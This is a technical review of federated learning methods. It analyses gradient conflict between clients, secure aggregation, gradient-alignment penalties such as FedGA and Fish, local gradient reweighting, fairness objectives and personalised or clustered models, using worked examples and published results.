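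Every version except FedAvg uses both the alignment constraints and normalisation, so no run separates their effects. Layer-wise treatment normalises each layer separately, so a layer with tiny gradients can move about as far in a round as one with large gradients. This may speed up the training of a deep network whether or not clients conflict. Separating the effects would require a run of FedAvg with each client's update normalised layer by layer, preferably with the previous update mixed in. There is some evidence that such rescaling would not be enough, since the adaptive server optimisers in the comparison, which rescale the average coordinate by coordinate, reached at most 42.7% on CIFAR-10.

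Hu and colleagues came closest to this control by including FedAvg with normalised updates in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, FedMGDA+ had a higher mean accuracy than this baseline and a smaller spread between clients, so choosing the weights to avoid conflict seemed to help beyond normalisation. But FedMGDA+ scored lower than ordinary FedAvg in both later comparisons, by about a point in Wang, Fan and colleagues' test and by 12 to 18 points in *CRAFT*'s. Hu and colleagues also found that FedAvg did best on average training loss, which is what FedAvg minimises.

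### Secure aggregation hides the conflicts

All these rules require the server to compare individual clients' updates. The secure aggregation protocol prevents this, because an update can reveal information about the client's data. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 58. The server receives 61 and −53, which reveal neither update, but their sum is still 8. Practical protocols also have to handle clients that drop out halfway, leaving random numbers that no longer cancel.

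FedAvg needs only this sum, provided each client first multiplies its update by its number of examples. Server momentum also works on the sum. SCAFFOLD needs a second sum, of the changes in the clients' control variates. The server cannot get the inner product of two clients' updates this way, because neither client can compute its part alone and the masks do not cancel in a product.

The two kinds of method are partly compatible. Projection and the shortest combination both return a weighted sum of the clients' updates, and the weights depend only on inner products and lengths. CRAFT adds the reference, which the server can send or each client can work out from the last two models it received, if it took part in both rounds. The clients could therefore compute the inner products under a heavier form of encryption, receive their weights, and then send masked updates already multiplied by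 those weights. This adds an exchange to every round, and a server that sees the inner products still learns whose data are alike. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, and CRAFT needs a separate inner product for each of the 20 layers.

FedFV would be harder to adapt because its server also uses each client's training loss and stores every client's latest update. Its best result on CIFAR-10 depended on those stored updates. A few hospitals might trust a shared server with this information, but secure aggregation exists largely so that millions of phone users don't have to trust a server with theirs.

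## Can training favour models on which clients' gradients agree?

Server rules such as projection change only how the clients' gradients are combined. Another approach steers training towards parameters where the gradients differ less. A step that helps one client then also tends to help the others, and may help people whose data were not in the training set. But the parameters where the gradients differ least are generally not the ones with the lowest pooled loss. This approach is worthwhile if the model predicts new data better despite fitting the training data slightly worse.

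### Ordinary SGD already favours agreement

Take two batches with losses $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let $g_1$, $g_2$ be their gradients and $A_1$, $A_2$ their Hessians at $\theta$. If SGD steps on batch 1 first, the gradient on batch 2 has changed by the time SGD uses it:

$$\nabla f_2(\theta - \gamma g_1) \approx g_2 - \gamma A_2 g_1.$$

The two steps together move the model by $-\gamma(g_1 + g_2) + \gamma^2 A_2 g_1$. In the other order, the last term is $\gamma^2 A_1 g_2$. Averaged over the two orders, the move is

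$$-\gamma(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}(A_2 g_1 + A_1 g_2) = -\gamma(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\nabla\,(g_1 \cdot g_2),$$

by the product rule. The extra term is a small step uphill on the inner product of the two gradients.

Two steps of gradient descent on the average loss also have a second-order term, $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\nabla\|\tfrac12(g_1+g_2)\|^2$. Subtracting it from SGD's second-order term leaves $-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{8}\nabla\|g_1 - g_2\|^2$. Compared with gradient descent, SGD therefore drifts towards parameters where the two gradients are closer.

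In the running example, the curvatures are 1 and 4, the optima are 0 and 1, and the pooled optimum is 0.8. Suppose one computer holds both losses and alternates between them. Starting from 0.8 with $\gamma = 0.1$, one gradient step on each loss leads to 0.832 in one order and 0.792 in the other, for an average of 0.812. The gradients differ by $4 - 3\theta$, so this average move up from 0.8 brings them closer together.

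Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, extended this calculation to any number of steps. To second order in $\gamma$, SGD over a randomly ordered set of batches behaves on average like gradient descent on $f + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} r$, where

$$r(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\|\nabla f_c(\theta) - \nabla f(\theta)\|^2$$

and the $f_c$ are the losses on the $N$ batches. The effect weakens as batches grow, because large batches have similar gradients. In centralised training, the batches come from everyone's data, so SGD aligns gradients across the whole dataset. In federated training, a client's successive batches all come from its own data, so SGD aligns them only with one another.

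### Between clients, local steps do the opposite

Now let the $f_c$ be the clients' losses. Two local steps of FedAvg from 0.8 moved the average down to 0.788. That is exactly as far as alternating between the two losses moved it up. More generally, the average after $H$ exact local steps is

$$\frac1N\sum_c \theta_c^H = \theta_{\mathrm{GD}} + \frac{\gamma^2 H(H-1)}{2}\,\nabla r(\theta) + O(\gamma^3),$$

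where $\theta_{\mathrm{GD}}$ is the result of $H$ gradient-descent steps on the pooled loss. FedAvg therefore behaves like descent on $f - \tfrac{\gamma(H-1)}{2}r$, which rewards disagreement between clients. This is the fixed-point bias in another form, since

$$\nabla r = \frac1N\sum_c(\nabla^2 f_c - \nabla^2 f)(\nabla f_c - \nabla f)$$

is the covariance between gradients and curvatures that appears in Mangold and colleagues' formula.

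Dandi and colleagues proved that one round of SCAFFOLD differs from one round of FedAvg by $-\tfrac{\gamma^2H(H-1)}{2}\nabla r$, and concluded that SCAFFOLD implicitly aligns clients' gradients. It aligns them only relative to FedAvg, because this difference cancels the equal and opposite term above and leaves gradient descent on the pooled loss, with no net penalty on disagreement.

### FedGA adds a penalty

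To get a real penalty, Dandi and colleagues proposed FedGA. At the start of each round, every participating client computes its gradient at the shared model, and the server averages these and sends back the result. Client $c$ then begins its local steps from a shifted point,

$$\theta_c^0 = \theta_t + \beta\big(\nabla f_c(\theta_t) - \nabla f(\theta_t)\big).$$

The shifts average to zero, so the server does not have to undo them. At the shifted point, the client's gradient is about $\nabla f_c + \beta\,\nabla^2 f_c(\nabla f_c - \nabla f)$. Averaged over clients, this is $\nabla f + \beta\nabla r$, so each local step includes, on average, a gradient descent step on the penalty $\beta r$.

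FedAvg has the opposite effect, so the net weight on $r$ is $\beta - \gamma(H-1)/2$. If $\beta$ is below $\gamma(H-1)/2$, FedGA reduces FedAvg's bias but does not remove it. If they are equal, FedGA matches SCAFFOLD to second order. If $\beta$ is larger, FedGA moves the target to the other side of the pooled optimum.

The table shows where each method settles in the running example. The FedGA rows use one local step, so the net weight is $\beta$.

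| Method | Settles at | Difference between gradients | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, $H = 2$, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.771 | 1.69 | 0.201 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.800 | 1.60 | 0.200 |
| FedGA, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.844 | 1.47 | 0.202 |
| FedGA, $\beta = 1$ | 1.053 | 0.84 | 0.280 |
| FedGA, very large $\beta$ | 1.333 | 0 | 0.556 |

A small penalty does almost no harm, but a large one leads to a poor model, because the gradients can agree where neither client's loss is at its minimum. At $\theta = 1.333$ both gradients equal 1.333, so both losses would fall if $\theta$ decreased. Even at $\theta = 1.053$, both losses are higher than at $\theta = 1$.

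If clients share an optimum, every client's gradient is zero there, so the penalty does not move it. For quadratic losses with equal curvature, $r$ is constant, so the penalty has no effect even when the gradients point in opposite directions.

### What FedGA gained

Dandi and colleagues split EMNIST, which has 47 character classes, among 47 clients, either at random or with one class per client, and sampled ten clients per round. For CIFAR-10, they used ten clients with IID data, all of which took part in every round. They tuned each method separately and counted the extra communication that FedGA and SCAFFOLD need. The table gives test accuracy.

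| Method | EMNIST, IID | EMNIST, one class per client | CIFAR-10, IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.3% | 82.9% | 73.1% |
| FedProx | 88.2% | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 88.6% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| FedGA | 88.7% | 86.0% | 74.3% |

FedGA's only large gain is on the one-class split, and the penalty may not have caused it. The best $\beta$ there was between 0.025 and 0.05. With ten local steps and a step size of 0.05, the smallest tried, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.225 before FedGA penalised disagreement at all. Unless the best runs used a single local step, FedGA was probably correcting part of FedAvg's bias, and its lead over SCAFFOLD needs another explanation. On IID EMNIST, the best $\beta$ was between 1.5 and 2.5, well above the threshold of 0.9 for ten steps of size 0.2, so the penalty was active, but FedGA beat SCAFFOLD by only 0.1 points.

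The training accuracies look more like the hoped-for exchange of training fit for test accuracy. On one-class EMNIST and on CIFAR-100 with two classes per client, FedGA fitted the training data much less well than FedAvg but scored higher on the test data. However, FedGA uses half its communication to compute the shifts, so it has trained less after the same number of rounds. SCAFFOLD, which has no net penalty, also overfitted less than FedAvg on EMNIST.

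On CIFAR-100, FedGA clearly reduced the difference between one client's gradient and the average gradient, but test accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 24.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On Shakespeare's dialogue, FedGA gave no gain for any $\beta$. Dandi and colleagues found that the clients' gradients were already similar on this dataset, probably because all the characters use mostly the same words.

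### Penalties for unseen domains

Agreement might matter more when the model has to work on a new kind of data. In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and test it on one it has not seen. Suppose cows stand on grass in one domain and in snow in another. Giving more weight to grass lowers the loss in the first domain but not in the second, while giving more weight to the animal's shape lowers it in both. A penalty on disagreement between the domains' gradients should therefore favour shape. It can't help if every training domain shows cows on grass, because the gradients then agree on grass too.

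*Fish*, the method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), rewards a high inner product between domains. It minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_c f_c(\theta) - \lambda\cdot\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{c<d}\nabla f_c(\theta)\cdot\nabla f_d(\theta).$$

An inner product also grows when the gradients get longer. In the running example, this objective has no minimum once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3125, because both gradients become long and parallel far from the two optima. Fishr, a related method, measures the variance of per-example gradients within each domain and penalises differences in it between domains. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a third method, AND-mask, which sets a gradient component to zero if its sign differs from that in most other domains.

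Differentiating Fish's penalty requires second derivatives, so the Fish paper also gives a version that needs less computation. It trains on the domains one after another and relies on the implicit effect derived above. Results conflict on whether this version increases agreement. The Fish paper measured cosines after each update on six datasets, and by the time the models converged, the cosines were always higher than in ordinary training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found lower correlation between domains than in ordinary training on coloured MNIST digits and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

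Running the sequential version across clients would mean passing the model from one client to the next within a round, which federated methods avoid in several ways. *FedILC* (2022) uses the covariance of the clients' gradients. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents FedIIR, which works with model parameters instead of sharing data or features and aims for accuracy on clients that never take part in training.

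*Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedOMG, which needs no extra communication. The server chooses a weighted average $d$ of the client updates that has a high total inner product with all of them and stays close to FedAvg's update. The total inner product is $N$ times the inner product of $d$ with the plain average, so if $d$ did not have to stay close to FedAvg's update, the server would give all the weight to a single client. For the gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-3, 4)$ from the previous section, that would be the first client, whose gradient conflicts with the other's, so maximising the total inner product does not necessarily avoid conflict.

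Nguyen and colleagues report that FedOMG outperformed recent federated methods on three domain-generalisation benchmarks, PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. The distance that FedOMG allows from FedAvg's update is proportional to the length of that update, so when FedAvg's update is zero, FedOMG's is too. Its gains therefore come from the path that training takes, and they do not show that changing the target of training helps.

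Any method that favours agreement may also lose useful features. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Inspired Federated Learning for OOD Generalization*, argue that a shared model typically keeps only the causal features common to all clients and discards others that could help on new data. If only one hospital sees patients with a particular sign of disease, the other hospitals' gradients do not support a feature that detects it, but a new hospital may need that feature.

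### ECGR reweights gradients within a client

Two methods from 2026 change the gradients on the client without comparing them with other clients' gradients. *Local Gradient Regulation Stabilizes Federated Learning under Client Heterogeneity* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, Exploratory–Convergent Gradient Re-aggregation (ECGR).

1. The client stores every gradient from its local steps in a round.
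2. It picks half of them one at a time, each time choosing the gradient that keeps the running sum shortest.
3. It multiplies the other half by a damping factor, usually 0.2, and adds everything up.
4. It rescales the result to the length of the original sum and sends it to the server.

Suppose a client computes the gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1.5)$. ECGR keeps the first, which is shorter, and damps the second, so the sum changes from $(4, -0.5)$ to $(2.4, 0.7)$ before rescaling.

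According to Luo and colleagues' theorem, this brings the client's update closer to the pooled gradient, provided that the selected half points closer to the pooled gradient than the other half does. That is a strong assumption, because the client selects gradients without any information about other clients. The theorem is false even under this assumption. In this example, the assumption holds if the pooled gradient points along the first axis, but the original sum is 7 degrees from the pooled gradient and ECGR's is 16 degrees from it. ECGR's sum is further away because the two gradients' errors partly cancelled in the original sum, and damping one gradient undid that.

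ECGR has no explicit objective. It changes nothing when all of a client's gradients are identical, however much the clients differ from one another. Luo and colleagues found that the selected gradients mostly come from late in local training. A client computes these gradients furthest from the shared model, so giving them more weight could increase the bias from local steps.

Tests of ECGR used ten clients and a very uneven Dirichlet split ($\alpha = 0.01$) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding ECGR to FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova or SCAFFOLD raised final accuracy by about 1 to 2 points, averaged over five seeds. At $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, the curves with and without ECGR were nearly the same, and with a different step size ECGR made FedNova worse.

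On LC25000, a set of tissue images for cancer diagnosis, ECGR raised FedAvg's final accuracy from 52.1% to 53.0%, and the gains for the other three methods were smaller. FedAvg had reached 61.5% earlier in training, so accuracy varied during training by far more than ECGR added.

### SpecGradFilter removes low frequencies

Yuan and colleagues found that clients' gradients disagree most in the low frequencies of the stored list of weights, so they designed SpecGradFilter to delete those frequencies. At every local step, the client applies a Fourier transform to the gradient of each convolutional layer, sets the lowest 5% of the frequencies to zero and transforms the result back.

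All clients use the same linear filter, so filtering their gradients before averaging gives the same result as filtering the average. With one exact local step, SpecGradFilter is therefore gradient descent on the pooled loss with some directions frozen. The model keeps its random initial values in those directions, apart from the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights. Training stops where the filtered pooled gradient is zero, even if the full gradient is not.

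The convergence theorem rules this out by assuming that the filter always preserves some minimum share of the pooled gradient. That assumption fails, for example, when the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, with subscripts for the coordinates, and the filter removes the gradient's second coordinate. Training from $(1, 1)$ then stops at $(0, 1)$, where the filter preserves none of the gradient. A large network may still fit the data well with 5% of the frequencies frozen.

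Yuan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 300 rounds with 100 clients, ten of them active per round. The table compares test accuracy with and without the filter. The first row is for centralised SGD and the others are for FedAvg.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 92.9% | 92.2% | 68.7% | 67.1% |
| $\alpha = 100$, nearly IID | 81.3% | 86.7% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
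| $\alpha = 5$ | 79.6% | 86.8% | 38.8% | 48.6% |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 76.7% | 85.3% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 57.1% | 78.7% | 29.2% | 40.9% |

These are the largest gains of any method in this section. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the filter also beat FedDyn, the strongest alternative tested, by about nine points over three seeds. Freezing those directions lowered test accuracy when there were no clients (first row), which is evidence against the restricted model generalising better. The benefit must come from how federated training proceeds. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain appears even when the clients' data are nearly IID, so uneven labels explain only part of it.

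Another part of the filtered runs' advantage is probably that they train faster. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, they needed 75 rounds to reach the accuracy FedAvg reached in 300. FedAvg's 81.3% on nearly IID data is also far below the centralised result, which suggests 300 rounds were too few for it.

The choice of frequencies matters. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, removing high or random frequencies, or rescaling the gradient, gave 59% to 60% accuracy. Shuffling the stored order of the weights before filtering brought accuracy back down to FedAvg's level. The filter worked only when the weights leading into one output channel stayed together in the list, which fits the earlier explanation based on long runs of same-sign gradients. Subtracting a local average from the gradient worked almost as well as the filter (75.9%).

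This structure is specific to convolutional layers. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, filtering the attention layers barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100. Filtering only the layer that first encodes the patches raised accuracy from 43.2% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.2% to 24.5% on CIFAR-100.

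## Is the pooled optimum the right target?

A model at the pooled optimum can still serve some clients badly, depending on how the clients' data differ. Better averaging cannot help these clients, because centralised training would produce the same model.

### Different parts of a task, or different right answers

Suppose two clients train a shared keyboard model. Client 1 has 900 examples in English, and client 2 has 100 in Spanish. Their gradients may conflict early in training, but a large enough model can learn both languages, so both clients get good suggestions at the pooled optimum.

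Now suppose both clients write in English and often type "see you". Client 1 always continues with "tomorrow" and client 2 always with "later". The pooled loss is lowest when the model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.9. If the keyboard shows only its top suggestion, that suggestion is always right for client 1 and always wrong for client 2. A larger network would not help, because both clients give it the same input. An extra input that distinguishes the clients, such as their region, would turn this case into the first one.

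### Do separate optima rule out a good fit?

*Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* argues that when clients have different optima, no shared model can fit all the data, and the model ends up oscillating. Its first theorem gives every client equal weight and bounds the pooled loss from below:

$$f(\theta) \ge \frac1N\sum_c\Big[f_c(\theta_c^*) + \frac{\mu_c}{2}\big(\|\theta_c^* - \bar\theta\| - \|\theta - \bar\theta\|\big)^2\Big],$$

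where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of the clients' optima and $\mu_c$ is the smallest curvature of client $c$'s loss between its optimum and $\theta$.

This bound is too weak to support the conclusion. Two clients' optima are always equally far from their mean, so the squared term vanishes for any $\theta$ at that distance from the mean. In the running example (curvatures 1 and 4, optima 0 and 1), the bound allows a loss of zero at $\theta = 0$, where the pooled loss is 1. A simple fix is to use the mean squared distance $V$ of the clients' optima from $\bar\theta$. The pooled loss then exceeds the average of the clients' own minimum losses by at least $\mu V/2$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of any client. In the example, this lower bound is 0.125 and the true minimum is 0.2.

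So the conclusion holds for strongly convex losses, but it applies equally to centralised training, since the bound concerns the pooled loss, not the algorithm. The conclusion need not hold for large networks, whose losses have flat directions. In the earlier two-parameter regression example, $(0, 2)$ fits both clients perfectly, but they reach different optima if each trains alone from zero. Client 1 stays at $(0, 0)$ and client 2 goes to $(0.8, 0.4)$.

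The paper's experiments also suggest that the higher loss on uneven splits comes from training rather than from a higher minimum. A text classifier for newsgroup posts reached a loss of 0.03 on a fairly even split ($\alpha = 10$) and 0.79 on an extremely uneven one ($\alpha = 0.001$), while accuracy fell from 74.8% to 44.2%. Dividing the same data differently does not change the pooled loss function, except that the weight on each example can shift if clients of different sizes count equally. A model that fits the data well therefore exists for both splits, but federated training failed to find it for the uneven one.

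The paper reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.997 between the final loss and the spread of the clients' optima, each calculated from only five values of $\alpha$. On CIFAR-100 the relationship partly reverses, since the spread rose from 0.97 to 1.10 between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$ while the loss fell from 0.50 to 0.21.

Once the model is among the clients' optima, the clients pull in different directions, so an average step may take it further from the mean of the optima. The oscillation argument relies on this possibility, but losing guaranteed progress towards the mean does not imply oscillation. In the running example, the paper's "oscillatory region" is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and FedAvg with five local steps converges steadily to 0.693 inside it.

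The model does oscillate when the server samples clients, as it did in these experiments, with ten of 100 clients per round for the newsgroup posts. If the server picks one client per round in the running example, five local steps take the model from 0.7 to either 0.41 or 0.98. Centralised SGD with the same step size and one example per step would take it only to 0.63 or 0.82. Sampling therefore causes fluctuation in both kinds of training, and local steps make it larger.

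### Giving badly served clients more weight

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question why the amount of training data should determine the target. On phones, that amount depends on who takes part, which may favour owners of expensive phones over most of the people who will use the model. Mohri and colleagues instead minimise the loss under the worst possible weighting of the clients,

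$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_c \lambda_c f_c(\theta), \qquad \lambda_c \ge 0,\ \sum_c\lambda_c = 1.$$

If any weighting is allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a softer version,

$$\min_\theta \sum_c \frac{p_c}{q+1} f_c(\theta)^{q+1}.$$

The gradient of the q-FFL objective weights each client's gradient by $p_c f_c^q$, so clients with higher losses count for more. Setting $q = 0$ gives the pooled loss, and a very large $q$ approaches the agnostic objective. The q-FedAvg algorithm applies the same weighting to client updates and adjusts the server's step size to the chosen $q$.

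| Model in the running example | $\theta$ | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled optimum | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| q-FedAvg's objective, $q = 1$ | 0.716 | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.209 |
| Agnostic objective | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| FedAvg, $H = 5$ | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.214 |

FedAvg's bias happens to help the worse-off client here because of the particular curvatures. With many more local steps, client 2's loss would rise to 0.5.

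A client can have a high loss even when the shared model fits its data well. Mohri and colleagues give an example in which two equally weighted clients have the same input. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled optimum gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, for losses of 0.29 and 0.84. The agnostic solution is 0.5, and both losses are 0.69. With a model of its own, client 2 could do no better than 0.69, while client 1 could reach zero. At the pooled optimum, client 1 is therefore already further from its best loss than client 2 is, by 0.29 against 0.14, and the agnostic solution raises client 1's shortfall to 0.69. Equalising the two shortfalls would move the probability the other way, to 0.8.

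On census data, Mohri and colleagues treated people with doctorates as one client and everyone else as another. The agnostic model raised accuracy for doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. The overall averages imply that doctorates made up only about 1% of the data. Li and colleagues' objective achieved a better trade-off on the same dataset, raising accuracy for doctorates from 69.9% to 74.1% and lowering the average from 83.2% to 82.6%.

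Their largest gain was on vehicle sensor data, where accuracy for the worst-off 10% of clients rose from 43.0% to 69.9% with almost no change in average accuracy. On Shakespeare's dialogue, accuracy for the worst-off 10% rose only from 39.7% to 42.1%.

*CRAFT*'s 2026 comparison on FEMNIST was less favourable to fairness objectives. The worst-off 10% of clients averaged 30.5% under FedAvg, 30.1% under the agnostic objective and 29.8% under q-FedAvg. Server momentum raised the figure to 40.8% without a fairness objective. FedAvg was probably far from converged in these runs, in which case faster training may help the worst-off clients more than reweighting does.

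The agnostic objective is also a poor fit for phones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the objective's guarantee on new data depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues recommend using clusters of clients instead of individual clients.

### A personal model for each client

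Reweighting cannot satisfy both clients who type "see you", but separate models can. Ditto, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed, trains a personal model $v_c$ for each client and ties it to the shared one:

$$\min_{v_c}\ f_c(v_c) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_c - \theta^*\|^2.$$

In each round, a client trains the shared model as usual and separately takes a few steps on its personal model, using the current shared model in place of $\theta^*$. The personal model never leaves the client, so communication is the same as in FedAvg. With $\lambda = 0$, each client fits its personal model to its own data alone, and as $\lambda$ grows, the personal models approach the shared one.

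In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, the personal models are 0.40 and 0.96, and the losses fall to 0.08 and 0.003. Training loss is always lower with a smaller $\lambda$. Clients share anyway because a client with little data overfits when it trains alone, which shows up only on test data.

According to the *Ditto* paper, the method reduced the variance in accuracy between clients by about 10% compared with fairness methods, with similar or better accuracy. Its results still depend on how the server combines updates. Replacing Ditto's averaging step with *CRAFT*'s server rule improved accuracy by a relative 6% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100.

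Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık (2026), in *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?*, compared six depths of personalisation, from using the shared model unchanged to fine-tuning all of it. They scored each by macro-F1 minus a penalty for computation, memory and communication. With 20 clients, choosing one depth for everyone scored on average 6.5% lower than choosing the best depth for each client, while using the shared model unchanged scored 28% lower. Both the single depth and the individual depths were chosen after the scores were known.

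Ditto did far worse when costs were included, and even with no cost penalty it fell about 10% short of the best individual choices. But the shared model had trained for only five rounds, so Ditto pulled the personal models toward a weak model. Simple fine-tuning also did better in *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), where fine-tuning the paper's own global model beat Ditto in every setting on CIFAR-100.

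### Sharing only some layers

Another approach shares some layers, with parameters $s$, and gives each client its own parameters $u_c$ for the rest:

$$\min_{s,\,u_1,\dots,u_N} \sum_c p_c f_c(s, u_c).$$

For the keyboard, clients could share the layers that process a phrase and keep separate final layers that rank the next words. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) notes that well-known methods of this kind, including FedPer and FedRep, fix the division between shared and separate layers throughout training.

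FedLAG, from *Towards Layer-wise Personalized Federated Learning*, uses gradient conflict to choose which layers to personalize. For each layer, the server counts the pairs of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity below a threshold, such as −0.1. The layers with the most such pairs stay personal, and the server averages the others.

Nguyen and colleagues tested FedLAG on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a fifth of them active per round. At $\alpha = 0.1$, FedLAG reached 85.2% and FedAvg 65.5%. The best competing personalised method reached 84.6%, so most of that gain comes from personalisation in general. Always keeping the last two layers personal gave 82.5%, and keeping the first two personal gave 72.8%. FedLAG kept five layers personal, so its lead over keeping the last two may not come only from choosing layers by gradient conflict. With three personal layers, it reached 83.6%.

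The paper's tables are also inconsistent. Keeping no layers personal should reproduce FedAvg, but that run scored 45.5%, which doesn't match the FedAvg result. FedLAG's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 51% in one table, 68% in another and 37% in a third.

Personalised accuracy depends partly on how many classes each client has. FedLAG scored higher at $\alpha = 0.1$ than at $\alpha = 0.5$ (69.3%), because a client with only a few classes has an easier task. A personal model can gain a lot by learning which classes its client has, even when all clients agree on what every image shows. That gain could disappear if the client's mix of classes changed.

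### Clustering clients

Clustering trains a model for each group of similar clients. With $K$ models, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K} \sum_c p_c \min_k f_c(\theta_k).$$

Training one model for all clients minimizes the pooled loss, and training one model per client is the same as separate training. If half the clients use one set of labels and the other half swap them, a single model can get only half the answers right on average, while two models, one for each group, can get them all right.

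The difficulty is finding the groups. *Clustered Federated Learning* splits a group when its average update is close to zero but individual updates are still large, and it assigns clients to the new groups by the cosine similarity between their updates. The split has to wait until then because clients with different classes also conflict early in training, even if one model could suit them all. Updates stay large later in training if clients need different answers to the same input, as in the paper's run with swapped labels.

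Other methods need the number of clusters in advance. *Lazy But Effective* (2025) gave one of them the correct number in its simulations, but notes that this might not be possible in practice. One baseline in *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) is a 2025 method that groups clients by the cosine similarity of their updates.

### When to keep the pooled target

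The pooled loss is well defined and doesn't require choosing $q$, $\lambda$ or a number of clusters. Centralised training minimises the same loss, which gives researchers a benchmark. Minimising it also produces one model that works immediately for a new client with no data.

The pooled optimum is, by definition, the best target for the average example. It is the best target for the average user only if users have equal amounts of data or the server gives them equal weight. However, Li and colleagues found that, compared with q-FedAvg, equal weighting made training accuracy more even across clients but test accuracy less even, probably because the model overfitted to clients with few examples.

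The main objection to the pooled optimum is that it gives more weight to groups with more data, so a small group can get poor results even if training works perfectly. How much pooling hurts the group depends on how well a model trained only on its data could do. In the census experiment, the pooled model was 12.6 points less accurate for people with doctorates than for everyone else. A model trained only on people with doctorates was 73.6% accurate for them, just 4 points better than the pooled model. The rest of the gap probably arose because their incomes were harder to predict, and changing the target would not remove it.
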